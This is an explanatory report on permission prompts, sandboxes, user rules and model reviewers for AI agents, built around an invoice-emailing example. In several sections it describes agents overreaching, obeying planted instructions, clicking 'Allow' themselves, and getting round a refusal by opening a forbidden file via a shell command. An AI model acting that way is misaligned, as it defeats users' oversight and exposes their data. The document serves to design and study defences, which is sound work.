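| Request | "Invoice agent wants to use Mail." | "Send one email to Ana Reyes, ana@reyes.example?" |
| Content | Not shown | "March invoices total 8,460." No attachment |
| User's instruction | Not shown | "Total March's invoices and email the figure to my accountant" |
| Basis | Not shown | Twelve invoices added, two drafts left out, with a link to the list |
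| Consequence | Not shown | "Ana Reyes will see the total. You cannot recall this email." |
| Answers | Allow, Always allow, Deny | Send once, Edit, Don't send |

The better version lets the user notice a wrong accountant, an unexpected attachment or a draft that should have counted. It follows four recommendations from Hossain and colleagues: repeat what the user asked for, show the exact action, state its combined effect, and let the user check the evidence.

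When an agent asks to send an email, the mail program or the operating system should show the user the recipient and the text, because a hijacked agent could describe its own message falsely. The system must then send exactly what the user saw. If the agent changes the address after the user clicks "Send once", the approval should lapse.

Software also has to work out the consequence of approving a request, and it can get this wrong. Hossain and colleagues built a program that traces which files went into an outgoing one, and in a separate test it detected 107 of 120 violations. A confident summary that leaves out a source file could reassure users about a request they would have checked if the prompt had been plainer.

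The prompt also needs protection. Fathi explains in *User Account Control* that when a program asks for administrator rights, Windows switches to a "secure desktop" so that malicious software can't imitate the prompt. Agents are another reason to protect the prompt, because an agent that can click and type on the user's desktop might otherwise press "Allow" itself.

### How long an answer lasts

A user's answer can apply to one action, to the rest of the session or indefinitely. Wang and colleagues found that the most common design lets users extend an answer to later requests. Each click on "always allow" gives the agent more permissions, which it normally keeps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had either run Claude Code with its permission checks off or told it not to ask again about shell commands.

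Users may not realise how much they are allowing. Zhong and colleagues show a prompt that Codex displayed after a user asked it to replace the word "hello" in one file. The prompt contained a long line of shell code and an option not to be asked again for "sed -i", a general command for editing files. A user who accepted this option to change one word would also have let the agent use the command on other files without asking.

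Michael and Roesner could find no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw a session's permission to read or delete files in a folder. A new session started without the permission, but the old session still had it if anyone reopened it.

Approval to send the invoice email should cover one message. Permission to read the invoice folder could last until the task ends, which would spare the user twelve separate prompts without giving the agent access afterwards. This would fit Microsoft's principle that an agent's privileges should be "time bound", but the folder settings in the Windows preview had no such option.

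### Refusal and silence

A user who clicks "Don't send" may want a different recipient, prefer to write the email personally, or not want the accountant to know the total yet. An agent that receives only a "no" has to guess the reason. It may then look for another way to finish the task, as developers generally want agents to do when they meet an obstacle.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a software developer describes refusing several of Codex's requests. After a while Codex stopped asking but carried on working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a user who refuses to let the agent open a password file could specify whether it may look for the password elsewhere or must avoid anything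 that needs the password.

The system also has to enforce a refusal whatever method the agent tries next. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents that were not permitted to open a file with their built-in reading tool but then opened it with an ordinary shell command. A rule attached to the file itself would have stopped both attempts.

If the user doesn't answer, the cautious default is not to take the action. The agent can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, for example by finishing the total and leaving the email as a draft. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a similar procedure for unclear plans, in which an unanswered question holds back only the steps that depend on it. If the user clicks "Send once" three hours later, the system should check before sending that the invoices and the message haven't changed.

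### Reported failures with files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub. The researchers classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks, and 83 as weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm.

User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the agent acted with automatic approval, typically because the user had turned on what programmers call "YOLO mode", after "you only live once". In 31, the user saw a prompt that didn't explain what the command would do to the files. For instance, "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation, but it runs whatever code the script contains. At least six reports belong to both groups.

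The two problems need different solutions, because a clearer approval prompt can't help someone who has switched prompts off. Inadequate user review was the least common of the three sources of failure in the study. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and weak safeguards in the surrounding software contributed to 218.

These counts don't measure how often prompts fail. People post about lost files and rarely about a prompt that prevented a loss, so the reports leave out most of the successes. The 80 cases also don't prove that prompts would have prevented the harm, since the same users might have clicked "Allow" anyway.

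The study does give good reasons to make actions reversible. Of the harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% involved a permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts or discards them. It asks in advance only about access that the user can't take back, such as reading a login key. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage. YoloFS held the changes from the other three for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and interrupted the user less.

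YoloFS can't hold back an email or a payment, and its final review still depends on the user's attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attention by giving 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants readily spotted faulty work when something visibly failed, but when a fault produced no error message, they often missed it and remained highly confident. A final review should therefore highlight surprising changes, such as deletions outside the project folder, and not just list 300 altered files.

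### Habit, deadlines and approval rates

Similar problems appeared long before AI agents. Research from 2012, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing apps. In 2007, Windows Vista introduced User Account Control, which asks for approval before system-wide changes. Fathi, then a Microsoft vice president, reported in 2008 that home users with administrator rights approved 89% of these prompts, and 91% after Vista's first major update. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could explain why they had seen a prompt, but 83% could with redesigned prompts. DeVaan reported in *Update on UAC* in 2009 that people found more than two prompts in a session irritating.

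Salerno and colleagues found the same habits among people who use agents at work. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. These answers could overlap. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike.

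Deadlines made people less careful too. One interviewee with three hours to deliver work would only test whether the agent's code ran, without reading any of it. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushed. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because a person who keeps clicking "Allow" before a deadline may just want the prompts to go away.

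Practitioners were more cautious about actions they might be unable to reverse. In the survey, 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. One interviewee kept backups and used Git, which stores earlier versions of files, but still preferred to delete files personally. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should state whether and how the user can undo an action.

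The participants were volunteers, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts and social media, and they described their own behaviour. People may well overstate how carefully they read, so these figures are better evidence of why people approve requests than of how often they notice a bad one.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

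The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If three of every 100 requests are unwise and an attentive user refuses exactly those three, the approval rate is 97%. To find out whether users are paying attention, a researcher has to know which requests users should have refused.

### The planted command

Anthropic ran an experiment that met this condition. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a study they knew only to be about coding. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

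Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to its model reviewer, a second AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions. The reviewer blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed six that testers had blocked.

The other two counts follow by subtraction. The model blocked 937 commands in total, including 800 that the tester did not block, so both blocked 937 − 800 = 137. Neither blocked the remaining 1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6 = 110.

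| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Model reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, asking a person to approve every command would have added very little protection beyond the model's. A system that ran a command only if both the person and the model allowed it would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), just six more than the model alone, which missed 116. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116, so people seem to have struggled with the same commands as the model.

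If users could overrule the model and approved blocked commands as readily as the testers approved ordinary prompts, the combined system would do much worse, stopping only 137 commands (13%). But users might be more careful if prompts were rare and each one explained why the model blocked the command. The experiment didn't test this, although Claude Code sometimes asks the user for permission after a block.

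The testers also blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

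There are good reasons to be cautious about the experiment. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to support making the model reviewer the default. The testers' own files weren't at risk, and people may reasonably take less care with a computer they know is only for testing. The results also cover only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. A fair comparison also needs the number of safe commands each side would have blocked.

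These weaknesses probably affect the size of the gap more than its direction. Even if real users were three times as attentive as the testers, they would block about 41% of the dangerous commands, less than half the model's rate.

The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study did better, refusing 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest prompt. They judged only 12 requests, half of them unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The tasks also differed, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the difference is what one would expect if people stop looking for problems they rarely find. People also approved most of the overreach in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which compared three permission designs in a study of 113 participants.

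### Approving a plan

Users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests, which suggests that they think harder about plans. However, a user who rejects a plan may want a better approach to the task and see no danger in the first one. The 39% rejection rate therefore shows that users take an active part in planning, but not that they would notice an attack.

Several things probably explain the difference. A plan usually arrives before the work begins, when the user is still thinking about the task. It can be written in ordinary language, and the user can compare it with what they wanted. It is also easy to change because the agent hasn't done anything yet. A prompt about one step interrupts the user in the middle of something else, often shows a line of code, and holds up the work until the user answers. Nobody has tested which reason matters most.

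Some systems let users edit a plan as well as accept or reject it. In the study *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people could add steps, rewrite them or split a step that contained too much, and the agent then carried out the plan one step at a time. Editing lets the user correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. But a model can write a convincing plan that is wrong, and the user may not know enough to see the mistake.

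For the invoice task, the plan might be to find March's invoices in Documents, add up the amounts and email the total to Ana Reyes. Before opening the folder, the agent can't know that one invoice is missing, that two files are drafts or that a supplier has planted an instruction in another. "Find March's invoices" also doesn't specify which files the agent will open, so a user who approves that step hasn't knowingly agreed to let the agent read a hospital letter. A step such as "run the setup script" is no more informative in a plan than in a prompt.

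A very detailed plan would be as tiring to read as a series of prompts, so a useful plan lists the things that determine the possible harm, such as the folders, the recipients, any payment and any step that the user can't undo. The system can then allow actions that fit the plan and ask the user again before the agent departs from it.

With this arrangement, the invoice task needs two approvals instead of fifteen, one for the plan and one for the finished email. The email needs its own approval because the total didn't exist when the user approved the plan. If an invoice is missing and the agent tries to write to the supplier, the user gets a third prompt because the supplier is a new recipient.

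*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* applies a similar idea to choices that a plan leaves open. If the plan doesn't specify whether "March" means the invoice date or the due date, and the answer would change the total, the agent has to ask before adding anything up. It also has to review any important changes to the plan before it reports the result. Because the agent does these reviews itself, they are better suited to misunderstandings than to prompt injection, and the operating system still has to check the folders and recipients independently.

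The timing of the later questions matters too. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), most current agents work from start to finish and leave the user to inspect the result. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants in that study preferred to confirm some steps along the way. An early check can save a lot of work, since if the agent chooses the wrong invoices, every later step will be wrong.

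Users can also supervise an agent without waiting for it to ask for approval. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes usage data in which experienced users approved fewer steps but interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for problems. This can work while an agent spends ten minutes sorting files, but an agent can send an email before the user has time to stop it.

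## Settling permissions in advance

An agent can send an email before its user has time to react, but the user can decide beforehand whether it may send email. Designers can settle permissions in advance in three ways. The operating system can confine the agent to a sandbox, where it can work without asking. The user can set a standing rule for a whole class of actions, such as "never spend money". Software can also infer permissions from the task or from the user's past choices. All three reduce permission prompts, but somebody has to decide before knowing exactly what the agent will try to do.

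### A sandbox policy for the invoice agent

The Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) policy below applies to a script that the invoice agent writes to add up March's invoices. The agent can't change the policy. The format follows the sample in Microsoft's 2026 preview, so field names may differ in the current release.

```json
{
  "version": "0.6.0-alpha",
  "filesystem": {
    "readonlyPaths": ["C:\\Users\\Sam\\Documents\\Invoices\\March"],
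    "readwritePaths": ["C:\\Users\\Sam\\Documents\\Totals"]
  },
  "network": { "allowOutbound": false },
  "timeoutMs": 300000
}
```

The script may read one folder and write to another. It has no network access, and MXC stops it after five minutes (300,000 milliseconds). It can't open the hospital letters because the policy doesn't list their folder. A working policy would also list the folders that contain Python. The preview included a function that finds tools such as Python.

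On Windows, the preview did not yet support lists of forbidden folders, so a developer couldn't allow all of Documents except the medical folder. Listing only the permitted folders is safer, because any private folder the user creates later starts out closed to the agent.

This policy would remove fourteen of the fifteen approvals that Microsoft's authorisation goal, read literally, requires for the invoice task. Listing the folder, opening twelve invoices and adding up the amounts all happen inside the boundary. The agent's main program, which contacts the model and the mail connector, runs outside the boundary and still requests approval before sending the email.

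Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%, which suggests that it also saves many prompts in real programming work. Anthropic makes Claude Code, so the figure is not independent, and it does not measure mistakes. A sandboxed agent can still add a draft invoice to the total or overwrite a good file in the Totals folder without asking.

The policy also doesn't control what happens to the script's output. If the script returns the full text of twelve invoices when the agent needs only one number, the main program can send all of it to the model's provider. IlSoftware.it notes that data an agent may legitimately read still needs fine-grained permissions and controls on communication.

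### Finding the smallest workable policy

A policy has to be loose enough for the agent to finish its work but strict enough to give meaningful protection. According to Clubic, MXC has three modes that help developers find such a policy. Enforcement mode blocks everything outside the policy. Learning mode blocks the same actions and records each attempt in a report. Permissive mode records the attempts but allows them, unless another Windows protection stops them.

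For the invoice agent, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Put copies of a few harmless invoices in a test folder and write the strictest policy that might work.
2. Run the task in learning mode and read the report. Suppose it shows refused attempts to open Python's own folder, April's invoices and the medical folder.
3. Add only what the task needs. Here that means read access to Python's folder.
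4. Repeat with differently worded requests until the agent finishes and the developer can explain every remaining refusal.
5. Switch to enforcement mode and ask the agent to open a harmless test file outside the policy. It should fail.

IlSoftware.it recommends much the same test for GitHub Copilot, using a folder that contains nothing confidential. The last step matters because a policy can look stricter than it is. Microsoft warned during the preview that its software sometimes generated overly permissive policies.

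Permissive mode can save time because the agent can finish the task and reveal all the missing permissions in one run. In learning mode, it may give up at the first refusal, so the developer discovers one missing permission per run. But permissive mode doesn't enforce the policy, so a developer should use it only with test data.

Copying every entry from the report into the policy would be a mistake, because the report shows what the agent tried to open, which may be more than the task required. If a planted instruction made the agent look for passwords.txt during a test, copying the entries would allow the agent to open that file in the next attack. A few test runs also can't cover everything a model might do. The agent may later choose a different method and need a folder that it never opened during testing. In enforcement mode the task would then fail, which is inconvenient but safer than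 allowing access to the folder in case the agent needs it.

The reports are available only for process containers on Windows. The invoice agent is better suited to a session container, which has its own account. Because Microsoft designed one policy format for several types of container, a developer could draft the policy in a process container, move it to a session container and repeat the final test there.

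Most users will never write such a file. In the GitHub Copilot app, a user selects a project and turns on "Sandbox new sessions", and later sessions start with the restrictions that the app provides. The user makes only this one decision, so its value depends on how carefully the developer chose the restrictions.

### Permissions that expire with the task

Someone might ask an agent to total March's invoices on Monday and check a supplier's contract on Tuesday. A fixed policy that covers both tasks gives the agent more access than it needs on either day. To address this, Microsoft announced Dynamic Permissions for organisations in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions*, an agent receives only the authority it needs for an approved task, and only for as long as the task requires. The permissions can shrink as the task changes, while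 the employee's own access stays the same.

Under such a system, the invoice agent might get permission to read the March folder and send one message to the accountant. Both permissions would lapse once it had sent the message, so the agent could no longer use them to follow an instruction planted in a contract on Tuesday. The organisation's policies also prevent an agent from gaining authority that its user lacks, and higher-impact actions can require a person's verified approval.

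Some part of the system has to turn "total March's invoices and email the figure" into a list of permissions. This is difficult because the request doesn't name a folder or an address. If a model makes the list, it can misinterpret the request and grant the wrong permissions, which Windows would then enforce.

Researchers have automated part of this step. MiniScope, one of the systems in Michael and Roesner's survey, uses a standard optimisation method to find the smallest set of privileges for a task. In a simple version of such a calculation, the software gives each possible permission *p* a weight w_p for how much it exposes, and a variable x_p that is 1 if the agent receives the permission and 0 if not. It then minimises

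Σ w_p x_p

on the condition that the chosen permissions cover every planned action. If both "send mail" and "read and send mail" would allow the invoice email, the software picks "send mail" because it exposes less. The result is only as good as the list of planned actions. If the plan includes an unnecessary search of the mailbox, the smallest sufficient set includes permission to read mail.

Microsoft also plans to reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves suspiciously. A related feature combines signals from the agent's identity, data, network and activity into a risk assessment that changes as the agent works. In Help Net Security's example, an agent that handles expenses reads a suspect instruction and tries to do something outside its job. It could then lose the right to approve claims but still review them. At the highest levels of risk, the system could isolate or stop the agent.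 These responses limit later damage only if the system recognises the problem, whereas an expired permission protects the user even if nobody notices an attack.

### Broad rules and narrow rules

People can also set limits themselves. Coding agents such as Claude Code let users write rules that allow, deny or require approval for particular tools, commands, folders and websites. It is hard to decide how much each rule should cover. Users still get many prompts if their rules are narrow, but broad rules also apply to cases they never considered.

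| Rule | What else it covers | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| Allow any command that starts with "python" | Scripts that delete files, upload them or start other programs | Allow one reviewed script, in a sandbox without network access |
| Allow email | Any message to anyone, with any attachment | Allow messages to Ana Reyes without attachments |
| Allow reading in Documents | The hospital letters | Allow reading in the March invoice folder |
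| Never spend money | A payment that the user requests next week | Never pay a new account, and ask about known ones |

The Python rule is especially risky because Python can run whatever program the agent writes. A user may add the rule after seeing ten harmless scripts, but the rule also approves scripts the agent hasn't written yet. Even permission for one reviewed script is too broad if the agent can edit it afterwards, so the system should check the script's hash or stop the agent from changing the file. A tight sandbox makes a broad rule much less dangerous, since a script can't upload invoices if it has no network access.

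Researchers have tried to reuse a user's answers without applying them too broadly. Conleash, a research system, applies an earlier approval only to later actions that stay within set limits on the tool and its inputs. When another system, Janus, was tested with simulated users, a rule that suited one decision did not always suit the next.

Writing rules about commands and tools also requires technical knowledge that most people lack. Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* examines rules about consequences instead. A user can decide whether an agent may spend money, send or publish information, delete something or read private data, and each rule applies to every tool with that effect.

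To apply permission rules, software must be able to identify each tool's effects. Yan built a program that uses an AI model to classify tools from their names, descriptions and expected inputs. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the model's instructions, the model identified the main action for 90% and the full set of actions for 69%. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When the program asked the user about uncertain cases, the share of tools that should have been blocked but could run without review fell from 14% to 11%.

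The program classifies each tool as a whole, regardless of what the agent asks the tool to do. A general file tool gets the same label whether the agent uses it to rename an invoice or erase a folder. Yan also didn't test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions, and considers the program too unreliable to be a security boundary on its own.

### An experiment with rules that people wrote themselves

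Yan then tested whether such rules help ordinary users, and fixed the categories so that classification errors couldn't affect the result. The analysis covers 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of emails, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were part of the requested tasks and seven were overreach.

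One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant. A third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the four consequences. Five actions had none of these consequences and ran automatically for this group.

| | Approve every action | Model review, then ask | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
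| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that decided on each action individually, with a plausible range of 8.1 to 32.1 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the requested actions.

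The model in the second group passed all seven overreach actions to the participants, and Yan had set its decisions before the study. The 53.9% therefore measures how people answered those seven prompts, not how well a model can block overreach without human help.

Setting rules in advance reduced prompts by about 40% compared with approving every action. It did not reliably save time, because choosing the rules also took time. Rules could save more time over weeks of use, since a user sets them once but prompts recur every day.

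### Why the rules gave so little protection

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The other 26 settled permission in advance, with 10 set to "allow" and 16 to "never". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 produced prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Participants had therefore explicitly approved about 90% of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

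Participants who wrote rules were also more likely to approve each kind of overreach when a prompt appeared:

| Overreach action | Approve every action | Model review, then ask | Own rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
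| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

Part of this difference may come from who received the prompts. Cautious people who chose "never" for private data didn't see a prompt about bank transactions, so those who did were probably more willing to approve. But this can't explain the lower overall protection, because the 39.6% includes the actions that "never" rules blocked. If the rules group had refused prompts as often as the group that was asked about every action, it would have blocked about 150 of the 245 actions, or 61%.

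Yan's data don't show why the rules group approved so much. Participants in that group may have felt that setting rules had already dealt with the risk. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so sense of control was a poor guide to how much overreach participants stopped.

Participants also often went against their earlier preferences. Before the simulated day, they answered questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group had answered "never" to an example of an overreach action and later received a prompt about it, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. They may have reconsidered for good reasons or simply clicked through, but the study can't show which.

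People chose some of the "ask" rules because the categories were broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the $35 airport ride that the user had requested. Both actions in the private data category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything the user had requested. Yet only ten of the 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". They couldn't know what the assistant would attempt, so "ask" may have seemed sensible.

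Yan suggests the settings page should show people which actions will trigger prompts again under an "ask" rule. The system could also propose narrower rules based on repeated answers. If a user keeps approving messages to Ana Reyes, the system could offer to allow messages to Ana without a prompt and continue to ask about new recipients. For actions the user can undo, a short countdown could replace the prompt and give the user time to cancel.

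### How far to trust the result

The experiment lasted about 11 minutes and didn't put participants' own money, files or messages at risk. They might think harder about a real bank account, but they might also become less careful after months of prompts.

Nineteen of the 35 people in the rules group joined later, when Yan was recruiting only for that group, so they weren't randomly assigned and may have differed from the other participants at the start. Yan therefore repeated the analysis with only the original random sample. The rules group still blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the group that approved every action, with a plausible range of 9.8 to 40.2 points. The late recruits don't seem to have caused the result, but this check includes only 16 people who wrote rules.

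Actions that go beyond a request also aren't always harmful. A traveller may be glad of $12 insurance, and few people would object to a call confirming a flight, so some of the approvals were probably sensible. The study is good evidence that "ask" rules leave most decisions for later, but it doesn't show how much damage the approved actions would have done.

### Why people caught more than the professional testers

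People who had to approve each action in Yan's study stopped 59.6% of the overreach, while the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The two figures measure different things. Yan's participants read short descriptions such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" and only had to remember that nobody had asked for one. The testers had to recognise danger in the text of a computer command.

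Yan's participants also saw at most 18 prompts, and for the group that approved everything, seven of them concerned overreach. Bad requests were much rarer for the testers, some of whom had answered far more prompts. But fatigue probably explains only part of the gap, because the testers did poorly even early in a session.

The instructions also directed people's attention differently. Yan told participants to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant". The testers thought the study was about coding, so they had a reason to concentrate on the code. Yan's participants also had less technical experience, but that is unlikely to have made them better at judging permissions in general.

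The preliminary questions may have helped as well. They were about an assistant that, without being asked, buys an optional extra, posts publicly, deletes an old record, looks through financial accounts or reads private messages. These examples closely match six of the seven overreach actions. The seventh, the airport call, had no close match, and 88% of people approved it, though it was also the least worrying action.

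Neither experiment isolated these differences, so the effect of each is unknown. The comparison suggests that people can catch a good deal of overreach when a prompt describes an unrequested action in plain words, but it is not evidence that they would notice a dangerous shell command.

### Predicting what the user would choose

If people leave most decisions open, software could try to predict their answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people in the US to train an imaginary assistant. Participants saw requests in eight areas of life, from entertainment to finance, and decided whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool. They could answer yes or no, permanently or just once. In a quarter of the permission questions, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need.

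Answers depended heavily on the subject. On average, people chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment requests but only 22.2% of financial ones. They also shared too much, agreeing about 78% of the time when the assistant asked for unnecessary data that they believed it needed.

The researchers built a predictor from two parts. One compares a user with people who made similar choices, much as a shop recommends products. The other gives a language model the first part's most confident suggestions, along with the user's earlier decisions, age group, education, gender and attitudes to AI and privacy. The language model then predicts whether the user would share the data.

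The predictor was right in 85.1% of cases. It would have shared 15.2% of the items that users wanted to withhold, and withheld 14.8% of those they wanted to share. When it answered only the requests it was most confident about, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these made up 25.9% of the total. Out of 100 requests, it would settle about 26, one or two of them wrongly, and leave 74 for the user. That is a useful reduction in prompts, but much smaller than the overall accuracy suggests.

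The predictor was less accurate for new users, scoring 66.9% when it had no earlier decisions to learn from. Of the 7,563 decisions in the test, 5,244 were permissions to share, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 69.3%. The predictor without history was still more useful, because it refused about two-thirds of the items that users wanted to withhold. Adding decisions from only one to four earlier requests raised its accuracy by 10.8 points.

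Accuracy also varied between people. The predictor made no mistakes for 12.7% of users, but its accuracy averaged 69.7% for the least predictable fifth. One user was willing to share travel and health data but usually refused to share finance and shopping data. Predictions for that person were right only 49% of the time, probably because the predictor applied habits from one area to another.

Wu and colleagues tested the system only on permanent answers, "always" and "never". More than half of the answers in the study applied just once, and those may be harder to predict because they depend more on the situation. The participants also made choices about an imaginary assistant, so the results don't show how accurately the system would predict decisions about their own data.

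Even a perfect predictor would reproduce the user's mistakes. If someone habitually shares data that a tool doesn't need, the predictor learns to allow that. For the invoice agent, it might correctly predict that the user would click "Allow" for the whole Documents folder, even though the agent needs only March's invoices. The task should therefore limit which permissions a prediction can grant.

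### What a survey of 21 permission systems found

Many research systems combine these methods. In their survey, Michael and Roesner divided the work of a permission system into three stages and ranked the options at each stage from least to most user control.

| Stage | Options, from least to most user control |
|---|---|
| State the policy | No user choice; ordinary language; security labels; fixed choices; structured rules; any policy, including program code |
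| Turn it into rules for the software | No user input; AI prediction; AI translation of the user's words; fixed translation; the user's policy exactly as written |
| Enforce it | Trust the agent; leave it to an outside tool; AI review; AI-written checks for each request; AI-written checks based on the policy; ordinary software; ask the user |

Suppose a user writes, "Only send totals, and only to Ana." An AI model might turn this into a rule that allows only emails to Ana's address without attachments. Ordinary software could then check every message against the rule. This would reliably stop an email to a stranger, but the rule leaves out the limit to totals, so the agent could still paste a full invoice into a message to Ana.

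Michael and Roesner identified three main aims in the proposals. Twelve of the 21 tried to spare users the work of writing detailed policies. Eleven expressed policies formally, for example with the labels used in information flow control. Twelve enforced policies deterministically, which normally means that the same action under the same rule always gets the same result. Michael and Roesner concluded that no proposal fully achieved all three aims, and that AC4A and Prudentia came closest. AC4A accepts ordinary language, but its formal rules are incomplete and it relies on outside tools that may use AI for enforcement. Prudentia, the flow-control system from Microsoft researchers, has formal labels but prompts the user too often.

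The conclusion is less clear-cut than it sounds, because one system, FORGE, appears in the survey's lists for all three aims. Users write its policies in ordinary language, and FORGE expresses them formally and normally enforces them without AI. It may still not "fully" achieve the three aims if a model can mistranslate the user's words. The survey also counts asking the user as deterministic enforcement, which is a loose use of the term because a person may approve a request one day and refuse it the next.

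None of the 21 proposals included a proof that its enforcement software was correct. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. Someone who gives an agent access to a folder for one task may therefore be unable to withdraw that access while the agent is still working.

The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026 generally gave users more ways to change permissions later, but made advance decisions difficult in other ways. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve actions beforehand. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking. Codex let users turn on automatic review by a model, but only for all tools in the session at once,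 so a user couldn't have file edits reviewed automatically and still decide on each email personally.

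## Letting a second model approve routine actions

People who choose "ask" for almost everything keep getting prompts and approve most of them. Some products send those prompts to a model reviewer instead. The best-documented case is auto mode in Claude Code, which launched on 24 March 2026 with an announcement that Claude "makes permission decisions on your behalf" (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a research preview for Team customers. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

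### How auto mode decides

Auto mode first sorts actions by the damage they could do. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without review. File edits inside the project folder also run without review, because Anthropic expects users to check them in the project's version history. The reviewer checks other actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and file operations outside the project.

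The reviewer works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same information before deciding. At launch, the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the tool output because it can contain planted instructions. When Anthropic added both, the reviewer did worse on a test set of overreaching actions. A version without the user's messages missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

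For the invoice task, the reviewer would receive the request to total March's invoices and email the figure to the accountant, and the proposed email to Ana Reyes. It could verify that the user wanted an email sent, but not that Ana is the accountant, because the agent got that from the address book, which the reviewer wouldn't see. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for better protection against planted text.

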